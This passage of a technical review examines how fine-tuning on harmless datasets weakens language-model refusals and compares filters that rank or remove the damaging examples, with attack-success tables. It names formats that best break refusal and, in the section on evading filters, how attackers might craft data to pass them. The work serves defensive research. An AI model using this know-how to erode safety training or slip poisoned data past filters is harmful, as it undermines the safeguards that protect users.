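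The best selections from Alpaca raised the ASR as much as 100 openly harmful examples, which raised it to 65.8%. On the cruder measure, which looks for stock refusal phrases, the three sets scored almost the same, between 94.6% and 95.8%. All three removed nearly all the refusals, so the gaps on the stricter measure mostly reflect how complete GPT-3.5 judged the answers to be.

The one-sided gradient score failed on Dolly. The examples it rated most similar to harmful ones did less damage than random examples, and those it rated least similar did almost six times as much damage as random ones. Filtering out the top-rated examples would therefore have left the more damaging ones in the training data. He et al. suspect confounding factors that the score misses. A surplus of examples like A could be one.

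With the refusing anchor, the ranking was correct on Alpaca but only partly correct on Dolly, where the bottom 100 examples had a higher ASR than random examples (17.5% against 8.2%). That difference may be noise, since the runs varied a lot (standard deviations of 12.0 and 5.0 points), but either way a low score on Dolly did not guarantee safety.

Guan and colleagues repeated the two-sided selection on the same model with a different set of 330 harmful requests, using GPT-4 to rate harmfulness on a five-point scale. The selected Alpaca examples led to an average of 3.52, against 1.13 for random ones. For Dolly, the averages were 3.40 and 1.21. These results strongly support the 2024 study's central finding that some harmless examples damage this model far more than others.

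The method is sensitive to the choice and number of anchors. When He and colleagues replaced the requests about illegal activities with ten about hate speech, the ASR for the top 100 examples from Alpaca fell from 66.5% to 40.2%, and the ASR for the bottom 100 rose from 3.8% to 11.1%. In a separate check, using five anchors instead of ten cut the ASR for the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%. A defender doesn't know in advance which anchors will expose the dangerous examples in a new dataset, and can't tell from the ranking alone whether the anchors were poorly chosen, since the method produces a ranking with any anchors.

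Guan and colleagues criticize this dependence on anchors and propose a score that doesn't use them. It selects examples with an unusually strong influence on their own loss, then corrects for short answers. These examples did about as much damage as those chosen by similarity, with averages of 3.47 on Alpaca and 3.71 on Dolly. Similarity to harmful data is evidently not the only sign that an example will degrade safety.

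### Moving the selection to another model

A ranking would be more useful if a trainer could compute it once on a small model and apply it to others. He et al. fine-tuned three other models on the Alpaca examples they had selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Fine-tuned model | Random | Top by representation | Top by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
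| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The selection carried over to all three other models, but less well to the less closely related ones. Representation-selected examples led random ones by 58 points on the original model, 43 on its larger sibling, 31 on Llama-3 and 15 on Google's Gemma. Gemma was trained at a lower learning rate, so its figures are not strictly comparable. Random examples also did more damage to these models than to the original, so there is less to gain from removing the worst ones. The results fit the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which the most damaging style differed from model to model.

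### A detector of lists and sums

He and colleagues found many lists among the selected examples. The Alpaca examples ranked highest by representation consisted entirely of lists and bullet points. Of the top 100 by gradient, 45 asked for a list, and about half of the top selections from Dolly had answers that began like a list. With the hate-speech anchors, 32 of the top 100 from Alpaca were math or unit-conversion questions.

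They then tested whether the formats themselves were the cause. Using only keywords, they found Alpaca examples whose instructions called for a list or a calculation, and picked from these at random. They also rewrote the answers of randomly chosen examples as lists.

| 100 Alpaca examples | ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Random lists | 39.4% |
| Random answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
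| Random math | 56.3% |
| Top by two-sided gradient score | 66.5% |
| Top by representation | 71.0% |

The rewriting test is the most informative of these because it changed the form of the answers but not the requests or most of the wording. In one case, it only added a number to the front of a persuasive essay about voting. Zhao et al. could not separate layout from procedure, since their numbered style also called for step-by-step explanation. The numbered essay explains no procedure, so layout alone can cause much of the damage, at least when it is introduced through fine-tuning. He et al. suggest that such examples may shift the opening of an answer from an apology to the first item of a list.

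The ordinary lists did less harm than the rewritten answers, perhaps because the keyword search caught many answers that weren't laid out as lists, such as a row of adjectives separated by commas.

The math result is harder to interpret. Many math answers in Alpaca are a single number or a short sentence, and Guan and colleagues found that answers of fewer than four tokens do severe damage regardless of topic, since training on them changes only the opening tokens. The short answers may therefore account for some of that 56.3%. He and colleagues also note that the outcome varied considerably between runs and depended on which math questions they drew.

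Together, these tests show that ranking examples by their similarity to harmful ones partly detects format. A keyword search for math problems, which takes almost no compute, found examples nearly as damaging as those selected by gradient matching. Using the model's internal states and gradients did help, since the examples selected that way still had the highest ASRs, but much of what they found could be found from the text alone.

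The harmful anchors may explain some of this. If the ten harmful answers give instructions in numbered steps, a harmless numbered list will resemble them just because of its format. Repeating the ranking with harmful answers written in continuous prose would show how much the ranking depends on format.

A format detector has some use because the format does weaken refusals. But it will flag many examples that a customer wants to keep, and it cannot remove a layout that all the examples share, just as deletion by length or tone cannot.

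The measured cosines are another reason for caution. The gradients of list examples had an average cosine of 0.05 with those of harmful examples, while the gradients of random examples averaged about −0.04. To first order, a negative cosine implies that training on random examples should make harmful answers less probable, but this training raised the ASR from 0% to 13.0%. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken refusal without pushing the model towards the harmful anchor.

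### Math problems reverse one of the rankings

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a good test because it contains only one kind of content and has an obvious measure of usefulness. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of its problems at a time and measured the model's accuracy on 500 others.

| 100 GSM8K examples | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 18.4% |
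| Random | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| Top by two-sided gradient score | 53.4% | 21.0% |
| Bottom by two-sided gradient score | 19.4% | 19.2% |
| Top by representation | 18.3% | not given |
| Bottom by representation | 47.3% | not given |

Gradient matching ranked the examples correctly, but representation matching reversed the order, so a filter based on representations would have removed the safer problems and kept the more dangerous ones. He et al. attribute this failure to the lack of a link between internal states and weight changes, and conclude that gradient matching is slower but more dependable across datasets.

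The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The gradient score used both harmful and refusal anchors, while representation matching used only the harmful one. Gradient matching also produced a reversed ranking on Dolly when it used only the harmful anchor. The missing refusals could therefore explain the reversal on GSM8K, and the proper comparison would have been a representation score with both anchors. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) later found in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* that adding a refusal anchor improves a ranking by representations.

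The accuracy figures are encouraging but inconclusive. With 500 test questions, each has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so 21.0% and 19.2% are hard to distinguish. But 19.2% is also hard to distinguish from the 18.4% that the model scored before any fine-tuning. The model learned so little from a hundred problems that the experiment can't show whether the safer problems are as useful for learning mathematics as the others. Fine-tuning on the safer problems also raised the model's ASR from 0% to 19.4%.

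### What remains after the worst examples are gone

Finding the 100 most damaging examples in a dataset does not ensure that the rest are safe. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so deleting the top 100 would leave 99.8% of the data. He and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the remainder. The closest they came to testing a defense was training on the bottom 100, which shows that Alpaca contains a small safe subset, but 100 examples would be enough for few customers.

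A filter has to rank the whole dataset correctly, including the many examples in the middle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* by dividing each ranking into five bands, from highest to lowest, and fine-tuning a model on 1,000 examples from each band, using three models and two datasets. If a ranking is sound, the ASR should fall from each band to the next. With the two-sided gradient score, this happened in one of the six combinations of model and dataset, Llama-3.1 with Dolly, where the ASR fell from 56.6% in the top band to 16.9% in the bottom one. With representation matching, it happened in none of them. When Dolly was ranked by gradient, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on the top band gave an ASR of 3.5%, compared with 38.7% for the middle band, so a filter that removed the top band would have deleted some of the safest data.

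In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested removal directly. They took 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest two-sided gradient scores from each set, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the other 8,000. They measured safety with DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ASR with Alpaca | ASR with Dolly |
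|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| After fine-tuning on all 10,000 examples | 61.75% | 80.5% |
| After removing the top 20% | 52.0% | 71.5% |

Fine-tuning on all of the Alpaca examples raised the ASR by about 51 points, and removing a fifth of the examples reduced that increase by about ten. On Dolly, the same removal reduced an increase of nearly 70 points by nine. The defense prevented about a fifth of the damage on Alpaca and an eighth on Dolly. Removing a random fifth might have helped a little, since it also shortens the training, but Zhang and colleagues report no such control. Scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples by gradient on a similar model took them three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

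Both of these groups were promoting their own filters and had to rebuild the older method, so their results may understate how well it works. The results also seem to depend on how it is rebuilt. For the top 1,000 Alpaca examples on Llama-3.1, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 11.0% on DirectHarm4, against 22.5% for random examples, while Zhang and colleagues measured 28.5%, against 26.25% for random examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) also used the two-sided score as a baseline, on 939,343 examples, and report that their gradient filter did better.

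Poor ranking may not be the main obstacle, however. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on random examples. They conclude that gradient direction affects the severity of the damage, but that ordinary fine-tuning can cause severe damage even when its gradients don't resemble those of harmful data.

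Guo and colleagues used only a harmful anchor, and the lowest-ranked examples in the one-sided ranking had already proved dangerous in 2024, with an ASR of 53.1% on Llama-2. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against the two-sided score. But if nearly every example contributes a little to the loss of refusals, deleting the worst fifth can reduce the damage but not eliminate it, however accurately a filter identifies that fifth.

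## Filtering by internal representations before fine-tuning

In July 2025, Li and colleagues released layer-aware representation filtering (LARF). It refines He and colleagues' representation matching by adding a refusing anchor and choosing the layer by experiment instead of always using the last one. LARF takes little compute because it needs no gradients. Ranking Alpaca on Llama 3.1 took half an hour on one graphics processor, while computing the gradients for the two-sided score took three hours on four.

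### Choosing a layer by its effect on refusals

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, around 30 in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which then transforms each token's vector separately.

To find the layer that affects refusal most, Li and colleagues had an uncensored model write 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous because of a single verb, as in "kill time". Safety-trained models wrongly refuse some such requests. These requests are useful for the test because the model is presumably about as likely to refuse them as to answer, so a small change to its weights can change which it does.

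The researchers then took one layer at a time, starting with the 11th, because earlier work suggested that the first layers play little part in safety. They multiplied the layer's weights by 1.1, counted the refusals, multiplied the original weights by 0.9 and counted again. They did the same with 1.2 and 0.8. If c⁺ is the number of refusals with the strengthened layer and c⁻ the number with the weakened one, the layer's sensitivity is:

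k = the larger value of (c⁺ − c⁻) / α, for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2

The 13th layer was the most sensitive in both Llama 3 (k = 370) and Llama 3.1 (k = 310), and the 18th was the most sensitive in Qwen2.5 (k = 280). For Llama 3, this means the two versions of the 13th layer differed by 37 refusals out of 110 if the maximum came from the 10% change, or by 74 if it came from the 20% change. Many layers behaved erratically with changes larger than 20%.

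LARF then scores the training examples at the chosen layer. The anchor set has 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories, paired once with harmful answers and once with refusals. For each group, LARF averages the internal states at the last token of the answer, which gives the vectors r_unsafe and r_safe. A candidate example z with state r(z) gets the score:

score(z) = cos(r(z), r_unsafe) − cos(r(z), r_safe)

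This is the same subtraction as in the two-sided gradient score, applied to states instead of weight changes. To check the choice of layer, Li and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples using each layer from the 11th to the 31st and fine-tuned Llama 3 on the top 1,000 from each ranking. The examples selected with the 13th layer did the most damage on all three sets of harmful requests they used.

The anchor categories broadly match the kinds of harm in those three test sets, which probably helps LARF in the experiments. A company worried about another kind of harm would need to choose its own anchors.

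### The two ends of the ranking

LARF works well as a detector. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 examples with the highest or lowest scores and tested them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They used Llama Guard 3, a content classifier from Meta, to judge the answers.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 riskiest | 1,000 safest |
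|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 9.5% | 39.25% | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 3.5% | 51.0% | 85.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 6.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 6.0% | 36.0% | 86.5% | 9.5% |

Fine-tuning on the riskiest Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.1 from 3.5% to 39%. Random examples raised it to 18.5%, so a little over half of the increase came from selecting the riskiest examples and the rest from fine-tuning itself.

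The right-hand column shows that in five of the six cases, the model was safer after training on the lowest-scoring examples than before any fine-tuning. Some harmless examples seem to strengthen refusal, at least on these requests. But a model that refused everything would also score 0%, so these figures would be easier to interpret alongside a count of refusals on harmless requests.

### Removing a fifth of the data

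Unlike a detector, a filter determines which data the customer trains on. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from each of three specialized datasets (programming, medical questions and mathematics), deleted the 2,000 with the highest scores and fine-tuned on the other 8,000. For comparison, they deleted 2,000 at random, a control that other studies of filters often lack. The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4, first with random removal and then with removal by LARF.

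| Training data | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 28.00% → 22.00% | 14.50% → 10.25% | 37.50% → 31.50% |
| Medicine | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.50% |
| Mathematics | 18.75% → 18.00% | 14.50% → 14.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

LARF lowered the rate by four to six points in four of the nine cases and by less than one point in the other five, an average of 2.7 points. The largest falls, of six points, are probably real, since they are a little over two standard errors if the runs are independent samples, but the smallest are indistinguishable from chance. Shen, Chen and colleagues' *SEAL* (2024), a filter that learns its ranking from a set of safe examples, did better than LARF with Llama 3 on the medical data, lowering the rate to 27.75%.

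Results on the medical data were similar for larger models. Filtering with LARF lowered the ASR from 56.50% to 55.75% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 36.50% to 36.00% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Only the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved clearly, from 26.25% to 20.25%.

The detection and removal tests scored answers differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. In the detection test, Llama Guard classified answers as safe or unsafe. In the removal test, GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a success, which is a stricter standard. But the change of judge cannot explain why LARF separates the extremes so well and then improves so little on random deletion.

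### Why detection gains more than removal

Part of the explanation is that the less risky examples are more numerous. Suppose each example in the riskiest fifth of a dataset pushes the model towards compliance three times as strongly as each of the others. Training only on the risky examples then changes the model a lot. In the full dataset, though, the risky fifth contributes 3 parts of the push for every 4 parts from the rest, so deleting it removes 3/7 of the total, or 43%, compared with 20% for deleting a random fifth. Deleting the risky fifth would remove 80% of the push only if its examples were 16 times as strong as the rest.

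The ASR also need not fall in proportion to the push. If a small dose is enough to break refusal, halving a large dose may change very little. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with harmful data in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to a set of mostly unrelated questions were then misaligned. Deleting the most influential fifth of the advice lowered that to about 40%, while deleting a random fifth made almost no difference. Training on only 5% of the advice, roughly 300 examples, still produced a rate of about 45%. Each filtering experiment used 12 training runs, so the small effect is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. Harmless examples may behave differently from bad advice.

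Removing examples works far better when a few of them do nearly all the damage. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) mixed 100 openly harmful examples into 1,000 dialogue summaries. Without a defense, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 answered 98% of harmful requests, counting any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. Filtering the data with their gradient-based method before fine-tuning reduced this to 1%. The harmful examples were a distinct group that could be deleted, and the remaining summaries did little harm, whereas Alpaca and Dolly contain no such distinct group.

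Some researchers dispute that the risk in harmless data is spread out. Reddy and colleagues, whose gradient filter was built for much larger datasets, hold that a small subset causes the damage. *Concept Influence* (2026) similarly reports that its rankings isolate the few examples most responsible when narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave generally. The disagreement is partly about degree. LARF's results clearly show that examples differ greatly, but a filter that deletes a fifth of the data works only if the other four fifths are nearly harmless, which is a much stronger condition. Li and colleagues tested only the two ends of their ranking, so least is known about the middle, where most of the remaining data lies.

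Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* that a single answer can mix useful and damaging signals, so deleting whole examples loses useful signals, while keeping them retains damaging ones. Their method, TOSS, trains one reference model on harmful data and another on useful data. It then excludes the 10% of training tokens that the harmful model finds most likely relative to the useful one. On a mixture with no openly harmful content, GPT-4o preferred the TOSS model's answers to those of a model trained on the unfiltered data 57.55% of the time on one set of safety prompts and 55.75% on another, where 50% would mean no difference. SEAL, which deletes whole examples, scored 51.82% and 55.57%. Selecting tokens instead of whole examples helped on the first set but made practically no difference on the second, so the mixing of signals within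 examples explains at most part of the problem.

Li and colleagues' training settings probably contributed too. In both tests, they trained small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights. In the detection test, these changed every linear layer, but in the removal test they changed only the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to earlier ones. Such light training may have done little damage for a filter to prevent. After random removal, Llama 3.1 had an ASR of only 11.0% to 14.5%, but the damage can't be measured without a score from the same judge before fine-tuning.

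Filtering may not protect some models, even if it keeps only the safest data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni became easier to jailbreak under most conditions when fine-tuned on the harmless recordings least similar to harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, it had complied with only 0.19% of harmful requests. Li and colleagues concede that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety, and suggest combining it with changes to the training method.

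### Losing the numbered lists

LARF's ranking, like the older ones, depends partly on whether an answer is a list. Among the 1,000 riskiest Alpaca examples, 516 had point-by-point answers when ranked with Llama 3, 558 with Qwen2.5 and 872 with Llama 3.1, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 Alpaca examples. Among the safest examples, only four or five answers in 1,000 were point-by-point. The riskiest answers were also long, averaging 333 to 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that refusals are usually short, so training on long, structured answers makes the model less likely to refuse.

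This matters to a customer who wants answers written as lists. In the programming dataset, an average of 259 in every 1,000 answers are point-by-point, but among the 1,000 that Llama 3 ranks as riskiest, 602 are. If the 2,000 deleted examples were also about 60% point-by-point, the filter would remove about 1,200 of the roughly 2,600 point-by-point answers, or nearly half. Random deletion would remove a fifth.

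The loss is not inevitable. When Qwen2.5 ranked the same dataset, only 288 of the 1,000 riskiest examples were point-by-point, hardly more than average, so most of what LARF removed was in other formats. Qwen2.5's ASR still fell by six points, as much as Llama 3's.

Li and colleagues checked whether filtering harms performance by testing models on programming, medical questions and mathematics. Models trained after filtering scored within one percentage point of those trained after random deletion. But these tests only measure whether a program runs or an answer is correct, so they would not show whether filtering had made a model worse at laying out an answer in steps.

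A customer with 1,400 lists left may well have enough to teach the format, but any number large enough to do that may also be enough to weaken refusal.

### Measuring a shift towards compliance

DataShield, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, starts from a comparison of Llama 3's internal states before and after harmless fine-tuning. The states for harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate, so the model could still distinguish the two. But after fine-tuning, its states for harmful requests had moved in the direction associated with complying.

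To find that direction, DataShield takes 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and averages the internal states over the tokens of each answer. Subtracting the average for the refusals from the average for the harmful answers gives the compliance direction v. An example's score is then the distance along v between the answer in the training data and the answer that the model would have given by itself:

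score(z) = [h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v

h is the average state over an answer's tokens, and v has length 1. The score is close to zero if the model would already have given a similar answer. LARF's score depends only on how the training answer relates to the two anchors, not on how the model would have answered.

In practice, DataShield uses the state at the last token of the request, because generating the model's own answers would take too long. Zhang and colleagues justify this shortcut by reporting a correlation above 0.9 between the resulting scores and GPT-4's ratings of compliance. However, each point in that correlation is a whole dataset's average, and the datasets included refusals as well as compliant answers. The correlation shows that the score can distinguish refusing from complying, but not that it can make the much finer distinctions needed to filter Alpaca,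 where nearly every answer complies.

To choose a layer, DataShield scores each one by how much of the variation along v lies between the harmful answers and the refusals rather than within the two groups. The highest-scoring layers were the 14th in Llama 3 and 3.1 and the 19th in Qwen2.5, each one layer higher than LARF's choice. Since LARF uses the state that leaves its chosen layer, the two filters may be using the same state under different numbering. Two quite different procedures led to nearly the same layer, which is decent evidence that the layer matters.

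Zhang and colleagues tested removal on general instructions instead of specialized data, and trained more of the model than Li and colleagues did. They used the same set-up as in their test of the two-sided gradient score, with Llama Guard 3 judging the answers to DirectHarm4.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Nothing removed | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 16.25% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
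| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 66.75% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 42.50% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 53.75% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 43.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |

DataShield prevented between 29% and 86% of the increase. The lowest figure was for Llama 3 on Dolly and the highest was for Llama 3 on Alpaca, where there was little increase to prevent. For Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, it prevented 58%, while the two-sided gradient score prevented about a fifth.

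Most of the apparent progress since LARF comes from a change in the test, though. LARF itself did far better here than in its own removal test, lowering Llama 3.1's ASR on Alpaca by 22 points, and DataShield's lead over it in the table ranges from less than one point to eight. Training here was heavier and used more varied data, so it did more damage and every filter had more to prevent.

One of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons can roughly substitute for the missing random-removal control. GradSafe, an older gradient method, ranked Alpaca almost backwards for Llama 3.1. The 1,000 examples it rated riskiest led to an ASR of 9.0%, while the 1,000 it rated safest led to 43.0%. Deleting the fifth of the data it rated riskiest still lowered the ASR from 61.75% to 58.25%, so shorter training probably accounts for only a few points of DataShield's 29-point reduction.

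Detecting risky examples still works much better than making a dataset safe by removing them, though the gap has narrowed. On Dolly, fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples that DataShield rated riskiest gave an ASR of 91.0%, while the 1,000 it rated safest gave 2.0%. Yet after DataShield removed the riskiest fifth of the data, training on the remaining 8,000 examples still gave an ASR of 60.0%, compared with 37.0% for 1,000 random, unfiltered examples. This is consistent with risk building up over many examples. On Alpaca, however, the same model had an ASR of 14.25% after filtering and 36.75% after training on 1,000 random examples, so the amount of data does not fully explain the results.

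Some of the published numbers may be wrong. For Qwen2.5 on Dolly, the results with nothing removed are identical to those of a different filter on Llama 3 on all three test sets. This looks like a copying error, so the table above leaves that case out. The HarmBench scores of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 before fine-tuning are the reverse of those Li and colleagues reported. Neither problem affects the general pattern, but differences of two or three points between filters are weak evidence that one is better.

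Zhang and colleagues also report no task scores, so it is unknown how much the extra safety reduces task performance. The riskiest Dolly examples came disproportionately from brainstorming and open-ended questions, and the safest from classification, extracting facts and answering questions about a supplied passage. Such a filter would therefore remove little of the data needed to train a document classifier, but might remove much of the data needed to train a writing assistant.

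A few of the flagged examples were not entirely harmless, such as advice on faking a fever to get out of school. This may be why an ordinary content classifier was surprisingly good at finding examples that weaken safety. Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly by the probability of harm that Llama Guard assigned, and fine-tuning on the top 1,000 examples raised Llama 3's ASR on DirectHarm4 to 82.5%, about the same as LARF's selection. But fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard rated safest still raised it to 66.75%, compared with 9.5% for the 1,000 that LARF rated safest. A classifier's scores can help find some risky examples below its usual threshold, but a low score doesn't mean an example is safe to train on.

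### A ranking learned from safe data

SEAL, the oldest of the three filters, requires neither harmful anchors nor a choice of layer. It gives every training example a weight and adjusts the weights until a model trained on the weighted data also fits a separate set of safe examples. In symbols, with wᵢ as the weight of example zᵢ and ℓ as the loss, it looks for the weights that minimize

L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) is the model that minimizes Σ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

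Solving this exactly would require fine-tuning a new model for every set of weights, so Shen and colleagues instead train two copies side by side, one on the weighted data alone and one on the weighted data plus the safe set. If the second copy fits an example worse than the first, learning the safe data has made that example harder to learn, and SEAL lowers its weight. After training, the customer keeps the examples with the highest weights.

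SEAL accounts for how examples act together in training, which scoring them one at a time cannot do, but it is much slower. Zhang and colleagues needed 40 hours on two GPUs to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples with SEAL, compared with half an hour on one GPU for DataShield and about ten minutes for LARF.

SEAL's results are uneven. Shen and colleagues report that judges preferred the answers of SEAL-trained models more often than those of models trained on a random selection, by 8.5% for Llama 3 and 9.7% for another open model. In Li and colleagues' removal test, SEAL left the ASR higher than random deletion did in four of nine cases. Hu and colleagues found that the ASR for their 100 openly harmful examples was 98% with or without SEAL. Zhang and colleagues report better results, with SEAL only one to nine points behind LARF. Li and colleagues' detection results for SEAL are best ignored because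 they list identical rates for its riskiest and safest examples in all 18 comparisons.

### Data designed to evade the filter

The training data discussed so far came from people who were not trying to defeat the filter, but an attacker who uploads data to a fine-tuning service might try to. Li and colleagues point out that the two-sided gradient score covers only the first ten tokens of an answer and could miss harm that comes later. LARF uses the state at the end of the answer and DataShield averages over all of it, so neither has this limitation. However, neither paper tested its filter on data designed to evade it.

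Hu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GradShield, which scores a training example by how it would change the first word of the model's answer to a harmful request. They altered the openings of the answers in the harmful examples in a way that might mislead the score. Without a defense, the model trained on the altered data complied with every harmful request. GradShield reduced this to 7%, compared with 1% when the data was unaltered.

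That result is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one fixed alteration, which they chose themselves. An adaptive attacker would keep adjusting the examples until they passed the filter, and on an open model with known anchors, the attacker can compute the same score as the defender. The altered examples were also openly harmful, so the test provides little evidence about harmless-looking data that someone has optimized to weaken refusal. Hu and colleagues exclude ciphers and backdoors because their method relies on a safety test of the finished model, which such attacks can pass.

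## Filtering very large datasets by their gradients

The removal tests on harmless data described so far mostly used about 10,000 training examples, but developers fine-tune models on far larger collections. In *Follow the Gradient*, released in October 2026, Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 instructions and answers. They treat lost safety as a problem of training data attribution, or tracing a model's behavior to the training examples that caused it. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, scores each example by how closely its gradient matches the gradients of openly unsafe answers. The score from He and colleagues uses the same idea, but SimpleLoRIF needs little enough computation to score a million examples.

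### Storing a gradient in 64 numbers per layer

A full gradient has one number for every weight in the model, so nobody can store a million of them. SimpleLoRIF compresses gradients by using the way they arise in a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For each token t, the layer receives an input vector xₜ. During backpropagation, the backward pass that works out how each weight affects the loss, the layer also receives an error vector δₜ. Its gradient is a sum over the tokens:

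G = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ

Each term is a matrix that contains every entry of δₜ multiplied by every entry of xₜ. SimpleLoRIF first uses fixed random matrices to shorten both vectors to 32 numbers. This roughly preserves similarities and leaves a 32-by-32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers. The method then approximates that matrix by the product of two vectors, u and v, which takes only 64 numbers. The similarity of two examples is a sum over layers:

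s(z, z′) = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

The compression comes from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to models with up to 70 billion parameters. *LoRIF* also corrects for curvature, meaning how the gradients change as the weights move. Reddy and colleagues drop this correction because they only need to rank examples, but it changes the order of the examples as well as the size of their scores. On GPT2-small, attribution scores computed with the correction had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the measured effects of retraining, compared with 0.06 for scores computed without it. However, Paulo and colleagues found that plain gradient similarity worked nearly as well as a curvature-corrected method for filtering bad advice, so dropping the correction may make little difference in practice.

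SimpleLoRIF saves much of its time by cutting the backward pass short. This pass starts at the network's output and normally takes about twice as long as the forward pass. SimpleLoRIF uses gradients only from the last four transformer blocks (layers), so the pass can stop after those four. It also needs less memory, which allows larger batches.

The choice of four blocks is based on a test with mathematics problems, in which Reddy and colleagues measured how well the gradients predicted which test questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four blocks gave 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. It is less clear whether the last four blocks are also the right ones for safety, since LARF and DataShield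 both found their strongest signals near the middle of the model.

SimpleLoRIF processed all of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight GPUs, or about eight GPU-hours. At the speed Zhang and colleagues reported for the two-sided gradient score, this would have taken about 330 GPU-hours. Most of the difference is probably because SimpleLoRIF computed its gradients on a smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B, which has about a thirteenth as many parameters as the model Zhang and colleagues used. With seven linear layers per block, the stored gradients would fit in about 7 gigabytes.

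For the unsafe reference, Reddy and colleagues took 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public collection of prompts with safe and unsafe answers. They grouped these by gradient similarity and compared each Tulu 3 example with the average of its nearest group. Grouping makes sense because unsafe answers range from fraud to threats, and the average of them all may not closely resemble any of them. But their method has no refusing anchor, which corrected the ranking in He and colleagues' experiments.

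### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

The filter deleted the 20% of examples with the highest scores, about 188,000, and left a dataset called SafeTulu. Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned four models on it, with three runs each. For comparison, they trained on all of Tulu 3 and on versions with 20% of the examples removed at random, by a language model's safety ratings, or by the two-sided gradient score. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with a GCG suffix optimized for each request.

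| Model | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | Two-sided gradient score | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Compared with a control that removed the same amount of data at random, SimpleLoRIF lowered the ASR by 15.0, 9.7 and 6.7 percentage points on the three small models and by 2.7 points on the larger one. The advantage was greatest on the Qwen model, which is in the same family as the model used to compute the gradients. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that scores work best on the model used to compute them, though four models are too few to be sure.

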